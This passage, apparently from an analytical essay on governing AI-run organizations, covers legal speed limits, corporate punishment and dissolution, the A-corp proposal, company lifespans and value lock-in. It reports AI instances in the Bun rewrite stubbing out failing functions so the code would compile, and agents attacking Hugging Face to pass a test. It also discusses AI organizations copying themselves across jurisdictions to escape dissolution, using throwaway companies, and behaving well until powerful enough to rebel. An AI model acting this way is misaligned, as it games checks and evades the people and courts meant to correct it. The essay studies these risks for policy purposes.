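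The law sets no limit on how fast an organization can carry out a harmful act that has no slow step. Breaking into a computer, for example, doesn't require a supplier's reply or an official's signature.

In the Google case, nearly five years passed between the filing and the remedies ruling. A company working 50 times faster could make as many successive decisions in that time as an ordinary company makes in nearly 250 years. By the time the judge ruled, it would long since have become a very different company from the one that was sued.

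### Half a million lines in eleven days

Some software development already involves very little waiting. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory-handling errors. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

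He did it in 11 days in May 2026, using an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. At the busiest times, about 64 instances worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that the translation went about 33 times faster than people could have done it.

Little of the work had to wait, and no customer or official had to approve anything. The program had 1,448 files, and many instances could translate different files at the same time. Two other instances checked each piece of work, with instructions only to look for faults. Bun already had an automated test suite with more than a million checks, which worked unchanged on the new version because the tests did not depend on the programming language.

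Sumner spent about three hours planning with Claude before it wrote any code, and he watched the work for most of the 11 days. Early on, Claude instances interfered with one another's unsaved work. Later, when functions caused errors, some instances replaced them with empty stand-ins so that the program would compile, even though it would not do its job. Each time, Sumner corrected the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

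Sumner merged the new code into the main version of the project on 14 May, at the end of the 11 days, but releasing it took much longer. Anthropic put the Rust version inside its own coding tool in June, but on 8 July Bun's team was still offering it to the public only as a preview. Willison (2026), a software developer, noted on 19 July that the latest ordinary release was the one from 12 May. The team had found and fixed 19 faults that the translation introduced and run 11 rounds of security review.

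If human engineers had also needed the 66 days between merging and 19 July, the whole project would have taken them 431 days, against 77 with AI, so AI would have made it less than 6 times faster. The comparison is rough because the team also improved the program during those weeks. The estimate of a year also comes from someone who works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude. But the result fits Amdahl's law, because once the writing took days, checking and release took most of the time.

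### Stock markets and the five-second pause

Stock exchanges have longer experience than almost anyone else in controlling machines that act faster than their supervisors. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of large companies was down about 9 per cent on the day.

Two American regulators published a joint explanation almost five months later. A fund company had used a program to sell $4.1 billion worth of contracts tied to a share index. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. Fast-trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster.

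An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price began to recover. No official could have stepped in that quickly. In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, American prosecutors announced charges against a British trader, accusing him of contributing to it by placing orders he meant to cancel.

Regulators responded with more automatic halts. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. From 2013 they replaced this with price bands, which prevent anyone from trading a share too far above or below its recent average price. Trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

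In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, also adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that catch mistaken orders before they reach the market. Knight Capital, a large trading firm, did not have adequate controls. In late July 2012 it installed new software incorrectly, which reactivated a defective function that it had left in its system years earlier. When the market opened on 1 August, the system no longer tracked whether it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

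The SEC (2013) found that Knight Capital's system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The company eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of the error. The loss nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The SEC announced the penalty more than 14 months after the error, in its first case under the 2010 rule.

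The rule had been in force for more than a year when the error happened, but a written rule cannot stop an order on its way to the market. The SEC listed controls that would have helped, such as one that compared the orders leaving the system with those that had entered it. An internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but these automatic warnings still depended on people to read them and respond in time, and nobody acted on them.

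Automatic halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015 the price bands set off more than 1,200 pauses in a single day, many of them in funds that hold a collection of shares. Because some shares were paused while others traded, investors struggled to work out what the funds were worth.

### Which public checks could run at the same speed?

Exchanges can halt trading automatically because every trade passes through them, a sudden jump in price is an easy sign of trouble to measure, and a pause of a few minutes does little damage. Some of an AI-run organization's business could be controlled in a similar way. Banks could refuse payments above a limit, and companies that rent out computers could cut off a customer whose use suddenly soared. Before accepting an order, a supplier's computer could verify the digital certificate that Arbel and colleagues propose for their A-corps. Developers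 could also have their systems report certain incidents to regulators at once.

Most wrongdoing is harder to measure than a price, since no single number shows that a loan scheme discriminates or an advertisement misleads. Software can pick out suspicious cases for people to examine, but it introduces its own errors, as METR's investigators warned about the AI agents they used.

AI could shorten some of the unnecessary delays in a lawsuit, such as the months lawyers spend searching documents and the wait for a free courtroom. Other delays are necessary, because each side needs time to study and answer the other's evidence, and an appeal cannot start until the first court has ruled. If both sides used AI lawyers, they might exchange their arguments in an afternoon, but a human judge would still need weeks to understand them. Replacing the judge with AI would remove that wait, but then no human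 would be judging the case.

Legislation is slow for similar reasons. The EU needed its member states' governments and its Parliament to agree on the AI Act, and people who would live under the law needed time to object. A legislature that passed laws in a week would make more mistakes, and the public would have less chance to notice them beforehand.

The American government showed in June 2026 that it can act much faster when it skips these steps. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to bar all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it shut off both the same day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government cited national security in its letter but gave no specific details. Anthropic believed the order was prompted by a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It said that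 in the demonstration it reviewed, the method exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

That is the company's account, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. But the order was certainly blunt. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to cut off Americans as well because it could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

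Courts can already act quickly without giving up a proper hearing. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order to stop something before hearing from the other side, then decide later whether it was lawful. The order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. Against an AI-run organization, this would work only if the harm could wait for a judge, and Knight lost its money in less time than a lawyer would need to draft the request. Somebody would also have to be able to make the organization stop.

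When harm would be fast and permanent, a slow check has to come before the action. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, however quickly the company invented it. The same requirement would add a human-speed step to an AI-run organization's work, and by Amdahl's law that step would limit the organization's overall speed. The requirement would help only if the organization could not go ahead without approval, and it would delay good products along with dangerous ones. Anthropic supports giving governments the power to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, but it warned that the standard behind the June order would stop essentially every new release by the leading developers if officials applied it to all of them.

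## Can the state still license, punish and dissolve an organization run by AI?

Even when a court decides years late, it can still fine a company, bar it from a trade or dissolve it. It can dissolve a company because the law creates corporations, and a corporation could not own anything without legal recognition.

Marshall's description of the corporation as an artificial being comes from *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*. The British crown chartered Dartmouth College in 1769. In 1816 the New Hampshire legislature altered the charter, without the trustees' consent, to bring the college under state control. The Supreme Court held that the charter was a contract, which the US Constitution forbids states to impair, and that the revolution had not dissolved it.

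Scholars of corporate law have found "talismanic meaning" in Marshall's description, according to *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021). The college won the case, even though the description makes a corporation sound as if it is entirely under the state's control. Justice Joseph Story suggested that a state could reserve the right to change a charter when granting it, and states soon began to do so.

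A company also depends on the state in its daily business. If a customer doesn't pay, the company can sue, and court officers can seize the customer's goods. A drug gang can't go to court, so it has to collect its debts by threats.

### Easy to create

Early American legislatures usually passed a separate act for each corporation and said what it could do. Today the Delaware Code lets any person or company, based anywhere, form a corporation by filing a certificate. The founders can state its purpose as "any lawful act or activity" for which the Code allows corporations, without naming a particular business.

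Chartering screens out very little, and a company can create other companies as easily as a person can. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* requires directors to be human, which is the main obstacle for an AI-run organization. Daeenabi argues that American states should drop this requirement and let corporations appoint AI systems alongside human directors.

Regulators screen companies much more closely when they license particular trades. A company needs permission to run a bank, sell a new medicine or audit a listed company, and regulators could refuse that permission to an AI-run organization just as they could to any other. But many ordinary businesses need no such licence, and a new licensing scheme can take years to set up, as the EU's AI Act did.

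### Punishing a company

Since 1909 American prosecutors have been able to convict a corporation of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work. Jurists had long wondered how to punish an entity with "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked", a phrase that Arbel and colleagues quote. The punishment is usually a fine, and shareholders bear most of it.

A conviction can destroy a company without any order to dissolve it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which employed about 28,000 people in the United States, audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Andersen's staff had destroyed documents about Enron, and in March 2002 prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice. Many clients left before a jury convicted it in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies. In 2005, when almost nothing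 was left of the firm, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong.

Andersen was unusually fragile because an auditor depends on its reputation and needs regulators' permission to work. The lawyer Gabriel Markoff (2013) studied listed companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that failed because of its conviction.

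Prosecutors have nevertheless been wary of bringing down another large employer. They often agree to drop or postpone a case if the company pays a penalty and promises to reform. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett collected hundreds of these agreements for his book *Too Big to Jail* (2014) and found that in about two-thirds of them prosecutors charged no individual employee. In 2012, for example, the bank HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion after it failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through its accounts. It avoided conviction, and none of its executives went to prison.

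Prosecutors might be less lenient with an AI-run firm. One reason to spare a large company is that a conviction can put thousands of innocent employees out of work, and that reason doesn't apply to a company without employees. Its customers could still ask prosecutors to spare it, especially if it ran their payments or their hospital.

### Revoking a charter

Under *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* (2023) in the Delaware Code, the state's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery, which handles company disputes, to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. The court can then appoint trustees or receivers to wind the company up. A dissolved corporation continues to exist for three years, or longer if the court says so. Under the code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, it can use that time to fight lawsuits, pay debts and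 distribute what remains, but not to carry on its business.

Lawyers call dissolution by the state the corporate death penalty. H2O's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), part of a free online law casebook, says courts use it only when a company's crimes are severe and continual. Its examples span more than a century and several states, and include an Illinois medical school that lost its charter in 1899 for selling degrees to anyone with $25. A Tennessee trial court revoked a Nashville baseball club's charter because the club played on Sundays, but in 1912 the state's highest court found the offence too minor and restored the charter.

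In 2018 Delaware cancelled the registrations of the companies behind Backpage, a website that repeatedly carried advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation. The companies were limited liability companies, a simpler kind of business entity that Delaware can cancel under a similar provision. Federal agents had seized the website seven months earlier, so the cancellation did little to stop the harm.

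In 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, tried to use the power against a much larger organization, suing to dissolve the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group that New York had chartered in 1871. She accused its leaders of spending its money on themselves. In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen refused to consider dissolution. He reasoned that the alleged misconduct had mainly harmed the association and its members, not the public, and that the law offered less drastic remedies. The rest of the case went ahead, and in 2024 a jury ordered the association's former chief executive to repay more than $4 million.

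That outcome seems fairer than dissolution, since millions of members had done nothing wrong. It also required a person the court could hold responsible.

### Who would go to prison?

Human managers fear prison, but Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, says that neither prison nor corporal or capital punishment applies to software. He quotes the law professor Lynn LoPucki as saying that colleagues, friends and relatives can also put pressure on a human who runs a company. A human who orders an armed attack risks being killed, while a program risks only the resources it spends.

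Delaware requires directors to be human, which gives prosecutors someone to charge, but most serious crimes require proof that the accused knew or intended something. A director who signed whatever the AI recommended may have known very little. Legislators can address this by punishing the failure to supervise. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a company warehouse, although he had delegated the job of keeping it clean. He was fined $250. With heavier penalties, such a rule would give directors a reason to find out what their AI managers were doing. It might also lead owners to hire directors desperate enough to take the risk for a salary.

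An organization might also do without human directors. Yampolskiy describes a loophole that the law professor Shawn Bayern found in the rules for limited liability companies. One person forms a company and signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides. That person then withdraws, leaving the company with no members and the program in control. Bayern's example was a business that runs Bitcoin vending machines. This may not work everywhere, because many states dissolve a company that goes too long without members. Even where it fails, an owner who wants to stay hidden can hire someone to be the member on paper.

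### What dissolution leaves behind

A court could revoke an AI-run organization's charter and a receiver could empty its bank account, but anyone with a saved copy of its software, instructions and records could start it again under another name. LoPucki noted that forming a new entity takes as little as an hour and $70 in some places. Arthur Andersen could not have been restarted this way after it collapsed, because its accountants scattered to rival firms and nobody could have brought them all back together.

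He also pointed out that an AI-run organization could copy itself to another jurisdiction and then dissolve the original. If it had copies in three jurisdictions, revoking the charter of one and seizing the assets of another would have no effect on the third. Human-run companies also move their headquarters abroad, but they have to either persuade employees to move or hire new ones.

Yampolskiy describes a "suicidal corporation". Because one company can create another, an AI-run organization could set up a company, have it break the law and then let it cease to exist. Victims could sue that company but would find nothing left. Human fraudsters already use shell companies this way, but they need people to sign the papers and carry out the fraud, and any of those people might later testify.

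Courts and regulators can act against software as well as companies. In 2021 the U.S. Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. This remedy works if the company has the only copies. Many AI-run organizations, however, would rent a model from a developer with millions of other customers, and a court would be unlikely to order the developer to delete it because of one customer's misconduct. The court could order the developer to stop serving that customer, but the customer might then rent a similar model elsewhere.

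### A company designed for AI managers

Arbel and colleagues think the law can govern AI-run organizations by controlling what those organizations own. They accept that humans often won't be able to foresee or prevent what their AI agents do. They argue by analogy that if the law could punish only employers, a Walmart employee who wanted to commit murder would have nothing to fear, and Walmart could not watch every employee closely enough to prevent it. They therefore want sanctions that work on the AI itself.

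An A-corp, the proposed human-owned and AI-managed company, would hold the money and computing power that its managers need whatever their goals. If it committed a wrong, a court would award damages, leaving its managers less to pursue their goals with. The argument requires only that the managers recognize that losing the company's assets would get in their way, not that they feel fear or care about the law.

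The proposal also gives the A-corp's managers a reason to watch one another. A manager could issue each AI worker a limited digital permit, allowing one instance to read emails, for example, and another to spend up to $100. The A-corp would have to answer for anything done with its permits, even if an AI worker had exceeded its authority. Managers would therefore give broad powers only to AI systems they expected to share their goals. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that choose badly to run out of money and disappear.

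Arbel and colleagues argue that dissolving an A-corp would be a real shutdown even if a copy of the model survived elsewhere. They compare a copied model without resources to DNA in a test tube. The copy would need to buy computing power to run, and sellers would prefer a registered customer they could sue.

They doubt that voluntary registration would be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with that AI, and a money launderer would rather not know who the other party is. They would eventually require AI agents to act in public only through registered A-corps, and require businesses to check that they do. A business that failed to check might have to share the liability.

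### How much must an A-corp stand to lose?

For seizure to deter an A-corp, a court must be able to reach its assets, and those assets must be large enough to matter. Suppose a company owns assets worth *A* and can gain *G* from a scheme that does far more harm than it could ever pay for. There is a probability *p* that a court will catch it and take everything. If the company cares only about its average wealth, it does better to obey the law when

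*p* > *G*/(*A* + *G*).

If the company can move its gain out of the court's reach before the judgment, it risks only its original assets, and the condition becomes *p* > *G*/*A*. The table shows how likely seizure must be to deter a company from a scheme that would earn it $1 million.

| Company's own assets | If the gain stays in the company | If the company moves the gain away first |
|---|---|---|
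| $10,000 | 99% | No probability is high enough |
| $2 million | 33% | 50% |
| $9 million | 10% | 11% |

The second and third rows describe the kind of A-corp that Arbel and colleagues have in mind, one with a business worth protecting. The first row describes Yampolskiy's throwaway company. The formulas don't include the size of the harm, so a company with $2 million has no more reason to avoid a disaster costing billions than a disaster costing $10 million.

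Lawmakers could require every A-corp to hold a minimum amount of capital or carry insurance, as many countries require of drivers. Arbel and colleagues say that customers making large deals may refuse to trade with an A-corp that could not cover its damages, but strangers it harms would have no such choice. Arbel and colleagues would keep limited liability for the human owners, at least at first. Courts could still hold owners personally liable if they had underfunded the company or used it to hide a fraud.

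### Goals that money cannot serve

Seizure also works as a punishment only if the agent still needs its resources when the court acts. An AI that manages a warehouse for years probably will, but an AI with a single task loses nothing it cares about if a court takes its money after it has finished. LoPucki's list of reasons why someone might put a program in charge of a company includes terrorism, and a program whose goal is one attack would spend everything it had on that attack.

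The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a less extreme example. They were trying to pass a test that would end within days, they held no property, and the threat of a lawsuit could not have made them any less likely to pass.

Arbel and colleagues consider a harder case, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue its real aims safely. They argue that A-corps would give such an AI a lawful way to grow rich, which would make rebellion less attractive. Other A-corps that profit from a stable legal order would also have reason to help defend it. These pressures could delay a rebellion while the AI expected to lose, but the threat of seizure would not deter an AI that expected to win. Arbel and colleagues concede that A-corps alone cannot solve the whole problem.

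### Finding the right culprit

A court also has to punish the agent that did the harm. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame for whatever Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as either succeeds, the law has to punish both, because otherwise one can take the blame while the other carries on.

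Arbel and colleagues' proposal would treat each A-corp, a company run by AI, as a separate legal agent. But copies of one model might not care which of them succeeds, and if they ran separate A-corps, ruining one company would leave the others free to pursue the same goal. The public register could help a court link companies with a common owner, but it would not reveal that AI managers working for different owners had the same goal. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs to discourage AI systems from creating too many companies, but those costs would have to be much higher than the $70 that LoPucki cites.

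### Responsibility without a human

Chesterman fears that AI personhood would let developers shift the blame to a "person" that owns nothing. He would prefer to keep people responsible by requiring developers to make a system's code traceable, imposing strict duties of oversight on them, and requiring financial security against possible harm.

The A-corp partly meets Chesterman's objection. It would own property, and the register would name its owners, so it would not be the empty defendant he describes. Chesterman would allow corporate structures for AI systems if necessary, provided that any limit on liability was transparent and followed the rules for other companies. He and Arbel and colleagues still disagree about what to do when no human could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues think that punishing the owner in such cases deters nobody, while Chesterman wants someone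 to have put up money in advance. Lawmakers could address both concerns by requiring A-corps to insure themselves.

For ordinary commercial wrongs, such as broken contracts or faulty goods, the state could probably license, punish and dissolve an organization run by AI about as well as it does companies now. Chesterman doubts that this would extend to a superintelligence, because licences, liability and sanctions all "presume enforceability", meaning that they depend on a state that can compel obedience. A superintelligence might foresee an attempt to restrain it, or persuade the officials involved to do what it wanted.

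An AI-run organization could weaken the state's control over it without being superintelligent. Hobbes was already worried about corporations much smaller than today's, which he compared to worms in the body of the state. Yampolskiy points out that American corporations have been able to spend freely on politics since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. An AI-run company could use its wealth to support politicians who would leave it alone, as human-run companies already do.

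### States have no charter to lose

Some governments may also shelter AI-run organizations. Delaware earns a large part of its revenue from the companies it charters, and a small country could also earn money by welcoming companies that others had banned. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries could refuse such companies access to their markets and to computing power. That threat would be much stronger against a company that needs American customers than against one whose customers and computers are all in friendly countries.

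If AI came to run a government, no court could revoke its charter, because a sovereign state doesn't have one. States usually end through conquest or because their own leaders break them up, as the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus did with the Soviet Union in 1991. Other states can seize assets, but Russia kept fighting after Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its reserves over its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The International Criminal Court can try leaders for war crimes, but its statute covers only natural persons, so it could not charge an AI.

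A government run by AI would control law enforcement within its own borders. A judge can send the police to seize a company's computers, but if a judge tried to have the government's computers seized, the police would take their orders from the AI running on them.

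## Would AI-run organizations die as companies do?

Most companies disappear without a court ordering it. A company can legally last forever, but about half of the companies on North American stock markets are gone within a decade or so. A short life limits how much wealth and power a company can gather and how long it can do harm.

An AI-run organization would have no founder or staff who grow old and retire. Yampolskiy calls such organizations "effectively immortal" and gives the example of a million dollars left invested for 150 years. At the returns of the past century, it would grow to $1.6 trillion before inflation, which implies growth of about 10 per cent a year. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, the sum would still buy about as much as $19 billion does today. But the example assumes that the organization would survive for 150 years, which very few companies do.

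### How long companies last

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies that traded on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a commercial database of company accounts, and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

Thousands of the companies were still operating in 2009, so nobody knew how long they would last. Leaving them out gave a half-life, the time it takes for half of a group to die, of about seven years. That was too low, because many of the longest-lived companies were among those left out. The researchers therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For each age, the method calculates what share of the companies that reached that age survived the next year, then multiplies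 these shares together. It gave a half-life of about 10.5 years, and two related methods gave 10.8 and 11.9.

A company's risk of dying was roughly the same at every age. One that had reported sales for 30 years was about as likely to vanish in the following year as one that had reported them for ten, and this held across business sectors.

Mergers and acquisitions caused 45 per cent of these "deaths", while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8 per cent. Most of the rest had left the stock market or were classed as "other". When one company buys another, the factories, staff and products often carry on under the new owner, and the harm they do can continue too.

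*On the Mortality of Companies*, a later paper with almost the same title, found instead that company mortality broadly resembles human mortality, with a high risk in infancy that falls as the company matures. The two findings may be compatible, because many start-ups fail before they reach a stock market and so would not have entered the data that Daepp and colleagues used.

A constant death rate also cannot be right for every company. Daepp and colleagues calculated that if about 10 per cent of companies died each year, some 4,500 out of 100 million would last 100 years and none would last 200. Yet several firms in Japan and Europe are many centuries old. The oldest was reputedly Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder founded in 578, which went into liquidation in 2006 when another company bought its assets.

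### What halving the death rate would do

If the risk of dying stays constant and the half-life is *h* years, the share of companies left after *t* years is

(1/2)^(*t*/*h*).

The table starts with 1,000 companies. With a half-life of ten years, about 3 per cent of them remain after 50 years. Halving the death rate doubles the half-life to 20 years, and about 18 per cent remain after 50 years.

| Years | Left with a 10-year half-life | Left with a 20-year half-life |
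|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 707 |
| 50 | 31 | 177 |
| 100 | 1 | 31 |
| 150 | Probably none | 6 |

The gap widens with time, so a modest advantage in survival can eventually determine which companies are left. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 are ordinary companies with a half-life of ten years, and the other 100 are AI-run with a half-life of 20. After 50 years, about 28 ordinary and 18 AI-run companies would remain. After a century, there would be about one ordinary company and three AI-run ones. This calculation leaves out new companies, which would keep joining both groups.

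### Why companies fail to keep up

The economist Joseph Schumpeter's chapter *Creative Destruction* (1950) describes capitalism as an evolutionary process in which new products, new ways of making or moving things, new markets and new forms of organization keep displacing the old ones. He called this "the essential fact about capitalism" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Creative Destruction*, 2022). Kodak is a standard example. One of its engineers built a digital camera in 1975, but the company made its money from film and filed for bankruptcy in 2012, after digital cameras had destroyed that business.

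Kodak knew about the new technology, so ignorance does not explain its failure. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman offered a more general explanation in 1977. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *The population ecology of organizations*, they thought that most theories of organization overemphasized adaptation and that organizations are largely inert. On this view, called organizational ecology, an industry changes mainly because old firms die and different ones take their place, as one species replaces another in a landscape.

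Hannan and Freeman later explained why firms are so rigid. Customers and investors favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Reliability comes from fixed routines, which are hard to change. Eastern Air Lines, for example, guaranteed a seat to every passenger who turned up for its shuttle flights, which pleased travellers but committed the airline to keeping spare aircraft ready. The routines that help a firm survive in a stable market can therefore kill it when the market changes faster than the firm can. Eastern stopped flying in 1991, after selling the shuttle, which kept running under other owners.

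An AI-run firm could abandon some routines much more easily. Retraining 50,000 people takes years and provokes resistance, while changing the instructions of 50,000 AI instances might take an afternoon. But Kodak's problem was partly that the old business was still profitable and the new one was not, and AI managers would not have changed that.

### States last longer

States die at a much lower rate than companies. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. About half of the states on a map of 1816 had disappeared 190 years later. If companies had a constant half-life of ten years, only about one in 500,000 would survive that long.

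This is not because states are better run. Fazal found that states between two rivals were especially likely to die, however they were governed, and that violent conquest became rare after 1945. She credits the decline in conquest mostly to an international norm against it, which the United States supported. A badly governed state can therefore last for generations, because the norm forbids other states from taking it over and most of its citizens cannot easily leave.

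An organization's lifespan depends on what can kill it as well as on how well it works. An AI-run company that has to win customers every year would face much the same dangers as any other company. An AI-run organization that controlled a country's power grid, or ran its government, would be protected as states are, even if it served people badly.

### Which causes of death would AI remove?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a company's risk of dying might depend on its age, and Daepp and colleagues review four of them. AI would help with some more than others:

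- Young companies lack skills and established relationships. An AI-run company could start with the skills of an existing one, though it would still have to find customers.
- New companies live on their starting capital, and the weak ones fail when it runs out. AI would help only by making the money last longer.
- Old companies accumulate rules and stale relationships. AI could rewrite the rules quickly.
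- Old companies become specialized for conditions that then change. A company of AI instances trained for one trade might suffer from this just as badly.

The finding that risk stays roughly constant with age suggests that these effects are small or cancel out among listed companies. If aging causes few of their deaths, preventing it would save few of them. A family firm that closes because nobody wants to inherit it would gain much more from managers who never retire.

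AI could also stop knowledge from leaving with the staff. In Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, a central AI sends out specialized copies of itself and then absorbs whatever they have learned, from customer conversations to engineering decisions. No employee could take that knowledge to a rival by resigning, although a thief might copy all of it at once. Patel says he is only 25 per cent sure that his picture is roughly right. The picture also depends on much better ways of merging what different copies know than today's usual method, in which instances leave one another written notes.

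Backups would protect an organization against fires, software faults and some attacks, but they would not restore its reputation or its money. Arthur Andersen could have kept copies of every file and still lost its clients. Knight Capital still had its software after its trading disaster, but it merged with a rival within a year.

An AI-run organization might also be able to hibernate. It could switch off every instance, store its files for a few dollars a year and start again when business improved. A human company cannot stop paying its employees for ten years and expect them to come back. The AI-run organization would lose its customers and contracts in the meantime, but it might accept that if its goal were long-term.

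### Copying a whole company

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, asks in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* why the best companies have not cloned themselves and taken over every industry. Evolution by natural selection needs things that vary, survive or fail depending on their differences, and copy themselves. Companies vary, and markets select among them, but companies cannot copy themselves. A successful company's new division may have none of what made its parent successful, because that depended on particular people working together. Branwen concludes that, apart from better technology, an average company today is probably little more efficient than one 50 years ago.

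Yudkowsky makes the same argument in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, writing that much of a company's character comes from its leading officers and that chief executives cannot reproduce by splitting in two.

The more closely new companies copy successful ones, the faster the average company improves. Suppose the companies that succeed and start new ones are 10 points more efficient than average, and a new company inherits a share *s* of its parent's advantage. The average then rises by 10 × *s* points with each generation. Over ten generations, it rises by 10 points if new companies inherit a tenth of the advantage and by 100 if they inherit all of it, provided that new differences keep appearing for the market to select among.

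A new AI-run company might inherit almost everything from an existing one. Patel imagines copying small teams that have worked well together, assigning the copies to a thousand projects at once, and then using the best organizations as templates for new ones. He expects selection to favor such firms at unprecedented speed.

Death limits a single company, but a population of firms that are copied well and die often can change faster than one whose members live for a long time. Markets would favour whatever helps a firm survive and spread. Pleasing customers does that, but so can hiding risks or moving to countries with weak regulators. This could happen without anyone intending it, and an owner who gave up such methods might end up with fewer copies of their firm.

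Exact copies also share the same weaknesses. Ireland's poor mostly grew a single variety of potato, the Lumper, which farmers propagated by planting pieces of the previous crop, and the blight that arrived in 1845 destroyed it across the country. Similarly, a new law, a clever fraud or a change in the price of computing could ruin a thousand copies of one company at once.

### Goals that could last for millions of years

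Companies also change their goals as their people change. A founder who cares about craftsmanship may be succeeded by an heir who cares about dividends. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence could end this kind of drift. The paper argues that it would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed statement of almost any set of values perfectly into the far future, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

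Storing the values is the easier half. Suppose a text of about 20,000 words takes up a million bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong in a year. A single copy would pick up about one error a year. With three copies, a computer can compare them every year and correct any bit on which one disagrees with the other two. An error would then survive only if two copies went wrong at the same bit in the same year, which would happen about once in 330,000 years. With five copies, three would have to go wrong together, which would happen about once in 100 billion years. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, so somebody who could reach all of them could still change the text.

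The meaning of a text can change even when its words are perfectly preserved. American judges, for example, have disagreed for two centuries about what the Constitution means. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people could preserve a mind along with the words. An institution could store AI systems that understand its values, restart them when a new question arises, and compare their judgements with those of the systems then in charge. Human institutions have never been able to do this, because they cannot consult founders who have died.

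An AI-run organization would also have to survive attack. The longest timescales in the argument apply to an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and give the means to defend itself. Such an institution would be a world government or something close to one. An ordinary company, even with a perfectly stable goal, would still have competitors that could drive it out of business.

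In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his argument that AI may make this century the most important in history. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and lock-in*, which Riedel co-wrote, partly filled that gap. It argues that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely.

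### Why they might die sooner

When a human company runs short of money, its staff may work unpaid for a few weeks to save their jobs. An AI-run organization would get no such help, because its instances stop running as soon as nobody pays for the computers.

Succession could also be a bigger problem for AI than for people. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November. A company that replaced its model each time would change its entire staff every few months, and the new model might behave quite differently under the same instructions, as those two did in Shen and colleagues' experiment. A company that kept its old model would avoid this but fall behind rivals that upgraded, and the developer might stop offering the old model anyway.

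Most AI-run companies would also rent their models, so they could die because a developer shut a model off, which human firms do not face. An organization that ran entirely on Fable 5 would have lost every worker and manager on the evening in June 2026 when Anthropic shut the model off. An organization could protect itself by keeping a second developer's model ready, or by using a model it could download and run on its own computers.

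A fixed goal could be a serious danger to a company in a competitive market. Nokia began as a Finnish paper mill in 1865 and later made rubber boots, cables and mobile phones. A company with the permanent goal of making the best paper in Finland would not have moved into those other products. A broader goal, such as making money, survives changes of product much better, and many companies already have it. So broad goals are the most likely to last in a market, and a narrow or eccentric goal would need protection from competition to last for centuries.

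A related problem, Branwen argues, is that a company's internal plans can be quick and clever but wrong, and the market corrects them slowly through profit, loss and bankruptcy. An organization with no such correction could pursue its goal with great discipline while its beliefs about the world grew steadily less accurate. A company like that usually goes bankrupt, but if nobody could bankrupt the organization, everyone else would bear the consequences of its mistakes.

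### Organization, model and goal

Whether an AI-run organization has died depends on whether one means the company, the model it runs on or the goal it pursues, since each can end while the others continue.

| Event | The organization | The model | The goal |
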